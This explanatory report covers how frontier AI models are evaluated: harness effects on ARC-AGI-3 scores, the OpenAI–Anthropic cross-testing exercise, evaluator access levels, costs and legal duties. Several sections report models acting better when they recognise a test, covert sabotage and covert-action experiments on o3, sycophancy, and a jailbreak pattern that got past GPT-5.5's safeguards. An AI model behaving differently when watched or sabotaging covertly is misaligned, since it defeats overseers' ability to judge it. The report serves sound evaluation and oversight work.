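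Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for a time horizon of about a work week for recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand. Human completion times for longer tasks also tend to be estimated, and METR found estimates less accurate than measured times.

AI agents look much less capable in OpenAI's data on its own research. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That implies a 50% horizon of about three hours or less. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses these data to argue that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do at work.

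Some of this gap may come from whose time each organisation counts. OpenAI presumably estimates how long tasks would take its own researchers, who know the code. If outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long, a three-hour task would take them 15 to 54 hours, a range that includes a work week. But that ratio comes from a small set of repairs at METR, and it cannot explain the difference in growth. Naam finds that from June to October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The mix of work also matters, since OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models.

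### Two harnesses for the same games

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn unfamiliar games without instructions. The model has to explore, work out the goal and reach it, and its score depends on how many actions it uses compared with people. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses and six settings for how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
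|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can carry only the notes it writes from one action to the next. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its models. It keeps the model's private reasoning between actions and replaces an overly long history with a summary, a step called compaction.

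OpenAI had already argued for this setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI reports that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to a sixth of the original amount.

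OpenAI says that it trains its models to retain their reasoning and runs them that way in its products. A test harness that throws the reasoning away handicaps these models, even if it treats every company's models alike. Any developer can turn on the same features, so the higher score they produce is closer to what a paying customer would get, and for Astra it also cost less to achieve.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a way to compare companies on equal terms. It also thinks a future AI with human-level generality should be able to solve the games using only its own notes. Outsiders can also read these notes, whereas the Provider Adapter passes along reasoning that only OpenAI can see.

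TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. This was a mistake because Astra's 99.9% came from a different harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

Scores from tailored harnesses can rank companies only if each company had an equally good harness. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. If the games and scoring were comparable, Astra's 99.9% shows that it can master the test, but not that it is better than Opus 5 at the test. Comparing a carefully tuned optimiser with an untuned AdamW has the same problem.

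Astra's scores also varied with the effort setting, from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. According to TNW, the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, and the published post gave 99.99%. The first figure matches the result at maximum effort and the second is close to the best of the six results, so OpenAI may have switched to the higher one. *Fortune* found that OpenAI also changed five other results after publishing them, and the company told the magazine that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points.

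The human score also depends on how it is measured. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimated from the records of play that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Both can be true, because a game counts as solvable if some people solve it. ARC Prize judges efficiency against the median number of actions among players who completed a level, so it leaves out players who got stuck, as METR's task lengths do. Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels.

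### What a full multiverse would take

A multiverse analysis of an AI score would have to cover choices about running the model as well as choices about analysing the results. Varying the analysis takes little computing because every version can reuse the same runs. METR's March study describes 12 curves, including the original. Combining these with two sets of tasks, three ways to handle task lengths (as recorded, capped or corrected) and three ways to score cheating gives 12 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 216 analyses, which an ordinary computer could probably finish within a day.

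Changing how the model runs requires new data. METR needs about 1,824 runs (228 × 8) for one model in one setup. Testing every combination of three harnesses, three instruction wordings and three compute limits would take 27 setups and more than 49,000 runs. The costs in ARC Prize's table add up to about $359,000 for 12 setups. Testing each setup with three wordings, and repeating every test three times, would raise that to about $3.2 million for a single model.

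METR and ARC Prize have each done part of such an analysis. METR varied the curve, the tasks and their lengths, mostly one at a time, but did not vary the harness or the prompts. ARC Prize varied the harness and the reasoning effort. Its Provider Adapter both kept the reasoning and used compaction, so the table does not show how much each contributed to the 37-point gap. Testing two more setups, each with only one of these features, would help separate their effects.

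The usual objection to multiverse analysis, that some options are less defensible than others, also applies here. Counting cheats as successes, for example, is like judging tutoring by the tutors' own quiz. A tester could leave that option out of the main spread and report it separately. To save money, the tester could first try each setup on a small random sample of tasks, then pay for full runs only where the choice changed the score.

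## Outside evaluators of frontier AI models

To do a full multiverse analysis of an AI score, a tester must be able to run the model as often and in as many ways as they like. Outside evaluators of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, rarely have that freedom. They cannot copy the model, they usually reach it through the developer's own servers, and they often have to finish before a planned release date. The developer decides whether they may read the model's private reasoning, switch off its safety filters or look at the numbers inside it.

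### Two companies test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their in-house safety tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reported Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published its own on the same day in August.

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models through the API, the interface that lets a customer's program send questions to a model. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its safety filters for the other, because the filters would have blocked the tests. OpenAI could read and quote Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic had to leave out every test that depends on a model's private reasoning.

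In Anthropic's largest test, a Claude model played the user, invented a situation and tried to draw the model under test into harmful behaviour. The scores come from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. A Claude model also scored the conversations and was not given the name of the tested model, much as CASP's assessors judge predictions without knowing who submitted them.

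Bowman and colleagues concluded that o3 and o4-mini were overall as well aligned as Anthropic's models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated criminals, for example with recipes for drugs and bombs. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, agreeing with users or praising them too readily.

In the largest test, o4-mini did worse than Anthropic's best models on many measures, including resistance to misuse. The ranking also depended partly on the style of testing, since o3 did better than the Claude models in long conversations but not when a second automated tester made many short attempts.

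In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user's requests conflicted with them. The Claude models were somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On difficult factual questions without web access, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more false statements.

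Both companies warned against exact comparisons. Anthropic's harness put tool calls, such as requests to open a file, into the conversation text instead of using OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of transcripts, most often by announcing a tool call and then not making it. In a test of secret sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their own set-up, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. The same fault later lowered OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

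OpenAI's tests had some flaws that hurt Claude's results and others that probably helped them. In one jailbreak test, the automated scorer often marked a polite redirection as a failure. Such errors affected every model but were more common for the Claude models. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI attributed most of the apparent gap between Claude and its own reasoning models to these errors. The prompts for the test of conflicting instructions came from people looking for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, so that test was probably easier for Claude.

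The most credible findings are those that favour the other company, since each company had a commercial reason to find fault with its rival. The numerical results are much weaker evidence, because each company knew its rival's models less well than its own. The companies exchanged results before publication to catch misunderstandings caused by this unfamiliarity. They did not test each other's newest models, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the reports came out. Bowman and colleagues expect such exchanges to remain a small part of their safety testing because they take so much work to organise.

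### What each level of access can check

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what evaluators can do with a model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have. It combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the one before. In the table, activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it works, and gradients show how small changes to the model would alter its output.

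| Level | What the evaluator gets | What this can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black box) | Answers and written reasoning, versions without safety training, control over filters, basic information, at least 20 working days | Whether the model shows an obvious danger, and whether known attacks get past its safeguards | Whether a danger is absent, or appears only after a hidden trigger |
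| AL2 (grey box) | Probabilities of words, control of sampling, further training on the evaluator's own data, details of the company's test methods | How likely a given answer is, and whether a little training brings out a suppressed ability | What the model represents internally but does not write |
| AL3 (white box) | Activations, gradients, full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data, more than 20 working days | Whether the model's internal state contradicts its answers, and whether the company's tests support its claims | Whether the evaluator has read the internal state correctly |

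AL2 makes it easier to measure how often a model gives a rare answer. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer, word for word, in 1 of 10,000 attempts. If ten million customers each ask the question once, about 1,000 of them will get that answer. An evaluator with AL1 who asks 1,000 times has a chance of 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10%, of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. An evaluator with AL2 can feed the answer to the model and multiply the probabilities of each successive word to get the figure of 1 in 10,000 without repeated attempts, but only for answers that the evaluator thinks of.

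Outsiders have had much less access than AL3. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Two evaluators, one of them the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run existing tests, but hardly enough to design new ones or repair a failed run. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may change the model before release, and the results then apply to a model the public never gets.

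Information from the developer is also hard to check. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This is useful if true, but METR would have needed to see those results to confirm it.

### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests are becoming less reliable because models can often tell that they are in a test. Apollo specialises in testing models for deception and wrote the piece with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. Their argument has four steps:

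1. Some models behave better when they recognise a test.
2. They do not always mention this in their written reasoning.
3. An evaluator who sees only answers and written reasoning therefore cannot tell how a model will behave in ordinary use.
4. Evaluators need access to the model's internals.

The best evidence for the first step comes from an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI on o3. They edited the model's written reasoning and measured how often it then took covert actions. Removing remarks about being in a test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Outsiders with ordinary black-box access cannot run this experiment because they cannot edit the reasoning.

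Apollo Research cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned a test in 0.8% of cases, but its activations showed signs of recognising one in 6.5%. Nobody can check the 6.5% figure against a known record of the model's internal state, so its accuracy depends on how well Anthropic's method reads activations.

Apollo goes further than the evidence when it concludes that evaluators must assume every black-box result suffers from this problem. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might block its release. The model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognising a safety test in 52% of samples, yet it still answered almost every question correctly. A model can therefore recognise a test without changing its behaviour. But Apollo learned about the recognition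 only because OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning, which supports the more modest claim that evaluators need to see more than answers.

Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, since it would be one of the evaluators to get the extra access. Its most practical proposal is that if a company's own testers suppress a model's internal signals of recognizing a test, as Anthropic's have done, outside evaluators should be able to do the same, unless the company can show that they don't need to. A company whose own testers use the method could not object that it is impractical, though it could still object that outsiders are harder to supervise.

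### Advice from the company under test

OpenAI's playbook deals mainly with a more ordinary cause of wrong results, which is a harness or budget that does not suit the claim being tested. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, evaluators should use the strongest set-up that a capable user would use. To compare two models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget in advance. To test a safeguard, they should imitate the strongest credible attacker.

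A model's measured performance can depend on how many tokens it is allowed to use. In a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking skills, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI recommends calling such a result a lower bound. It also recommends considering the expected cost of a success. If an attack works in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, a success costs $50/0.02 = $2,500 on average, which many criminals could afford.

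OpenAI now asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline with Codex, its own harness for coding agents. This would catch mistakes like the ones Anthropic made with tool calls, but it gives OpenAI some influence over how its own models are tested. The risk from that influence is small if evaluators can add their own tests. For example, the UK institute used Codex to build a custom attack on GPT-5.5, and the institute found a single pattern that got past the safeguards on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied.

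### Two parties with secrets

Developers limit access partly because they fear theft. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, who led a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, describe the risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026). They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies.

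A thief could copy the model's weights, or train an imitation on many of its answers. A competitor could learn how the developer prepares its data. An intruder could steal an evaluator's password or use an account that the developer forgot to close. Even grey-box access can reveal trade secrets, because an expert can work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities.

In the most relevant case, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other threats are hypothetical and that many of their examples do not involve evaluators, so their evidence shows what could go wrong but not how often. Google funded the project and has an interest in protecting its models, though the taskforce argues against blanket restrictions.

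Meta lost control of LLaMA because it sent out the model itself. To prevent a similar leak, a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators request activations or extra training through a restricted interface. Charnock and colleagues add ordinary precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire, supervised reading rooms, confidentiality agreements and logs of everything an evaluator does.

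Those logs expose an evaluator's secret questions to the developer whenever the evaluator runs the test, as happens with Epoch's FrontierMath problems.

Secure enclaves could protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The developer would load the model, the evaluator would load the questions, and only the agreed results would come out. A company could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving that a certain model produced a certain score without revealing the model. Charnock and colleagues think that both methods still need to handle large computations more efficiently, and enclaves currently require all parties to be online at once. Until these methods improve, an evaluator who wants to keep a test secret has to write new questions for each model or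 trust the developer.

### National institutes compare their methods

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models. When institutes run the same protocol, differences between their results can show how much the results depend on who does the testing, as in the many-analyst study of brain scans. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three joint exercises by an international network of these institutes, in November 2024 and in February and July 2025.

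The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the members tested one model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, documented their methods and debugged the code together. Their first lesson was about the effect of small differences in method. Debugging together makes mistakes less likely, but it also makes any later agreement between their results weaker evidence, because the teams no longer worked separately.

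In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led an exercise to check whether test results change with the language of the questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) also used the exercise to compare AI scorers with human scorers. The comparison matters because an automated scorer can make one company's models look worse than they are, as OpenAI found with Claude.

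The third exercise covered AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led those on cybersecurity. Nine members took part, but the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that only three ran the cybersecurity tests. The number of members named on a joint report can therefore be much larger than the number of independent results.

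The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no later exercise by the network. Two members, the Singaporean and Korean institutes, have continued on a smaller scale. The third exercise had shown that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the two institutes followed up by testing agents on 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee.

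### What a credible test costs

Outside evaluators with enough access to a model may still lack the money to test it. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of published costs, reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. That averages about $1.84 per run, but one attempt at the GAIA benchmark can cost $2,829 for a single agent.

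The harness greatly affects the price of an evaluation. The Exgentic project spent $22,000 testing different agent configurations and found that the most expensive cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. Paying more does not reliably buy a better result. On GAIA, one agent scored 28.5% for $2,828 and another 57.6% for $1,686.

The leaderboard's $40,000 paid for only one run of each agent on each task. Eight runs would cost about $320,000, but they would reduce the random error from run-to-run variation to about a third (1/√8) and show how reliable each agent is. On the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, an agent's score can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% if it has to succeed eight times in a row. If the agent had a 60% chance on every task, it would pass only 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, of tasks all eight times. So it handles some tasks almost every time and others rarely, which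 a single run cannot show.

Researchers have found ways to reduce these costs, but they work best where testing is already cheap:

| Kind of test | Reduction that roughly preserves the ranking | How |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions with short answers | 100 to 200 times | Ask a small, well-chosen sample |
| Agents using tools | 2 to 3.5 times | Keep only tasks that 30–70% of past attempts passed |
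| Tasks in which the model or agent must train other models | Almost none | No general method |

Evaluators can rank agents efficiently by using only tasks of medium difficulty, because nearly all agents pass the easy tasks and fail the hard ones. In safety testing, leaving out the hard tasks can remove the most important ones, because a new dangerous ability would first appear as a success on a task that every earlier model had failed. Evaluators can also give the model less computing time, but the developer can then object that they never tested it properly, as Google did in the chip dispute.

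*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* recommends publishing the full record of every run in a common format, so that companies, universities and journalists don't each have to pay for the same test. This would save money, but someone who reuses another team's records has not checked how that team ran the model. A reasonable compromise is to reuse most of the records and rerun a random sample. Repeating 5% of the leaderboard's runs would cost about $2,000 at the average price.

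### Pledges and legal duties

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed outside evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to doing so regardless of what its rivals did, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it. Evaluators inside a company could follow a model throughout its development instead of testing it for a few days at the end, but they could also come to depend on the colleagues they are supposed to check. The value of the pledges depends on whether the evaluators can choose their own tests, publish the results and stay after a critical report.

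The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, and this legal duty is harder to withdraw than a pledge. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice commit to giving independent evaluators enough access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues report that the code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, about four times what the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had.

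The code also calls for "appropriate" access but does not say exactly what that is. It may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, so they regard access to activations as beyond the state of the art. Apollo Research wants regulators to treat access to activations as part of the state of the art for tests of whether people could lose control of a model. It points out that the code already mentions activations and gradients among the things a company's own evaluators may need. Until regulators decide, a company can offer AL1 and plausibly claim to comply.

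In the United States, Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. As with the European code, how much auditors can find will depend on the access they get.

### Who pays, who may publish and who can end access

An evaluator can depend on a company for early access as well as for money. Apollo works with all the leading developers and has run a research project with OpenAI, and its head, Marius Hobbhahn, helped arrange the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic. These connections give Apollo experience that few others have, but also a lot to lose from a dispute with a developer.

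Public funding reduces this dependence but subjects evaluators to the government's priorities. Hurel and colleagues note that in 2025 the US government refocused its testing centre on national security, including searching for hidden weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems. A centre with that mandate may be independent of American developers but spend less time on their models.

Evaluators' right to publish matters as much as their funding. A confidentiality agreement can protect a developer's trade secrets, but it can also keep a bad result from being published. OpenAI's contract with Epoch kept the funding of a benchmark secret for a time. A better contract would give the developer a fixed period to remove technical secrets from a report, but no power over its conclusions. Evaluators could also register their tests with a third party before they start, so that readers would know if a result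 was left unpublished.

The developer's strongest power is to end access. Testing before release is still largely voluntary, so a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluators back. It can also withdraw the model, and then nobody outside the company can rerun the test if the company disputes a finding. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep stable access to the version they tested, even after newer ones replace it, so that others can repeat the work.
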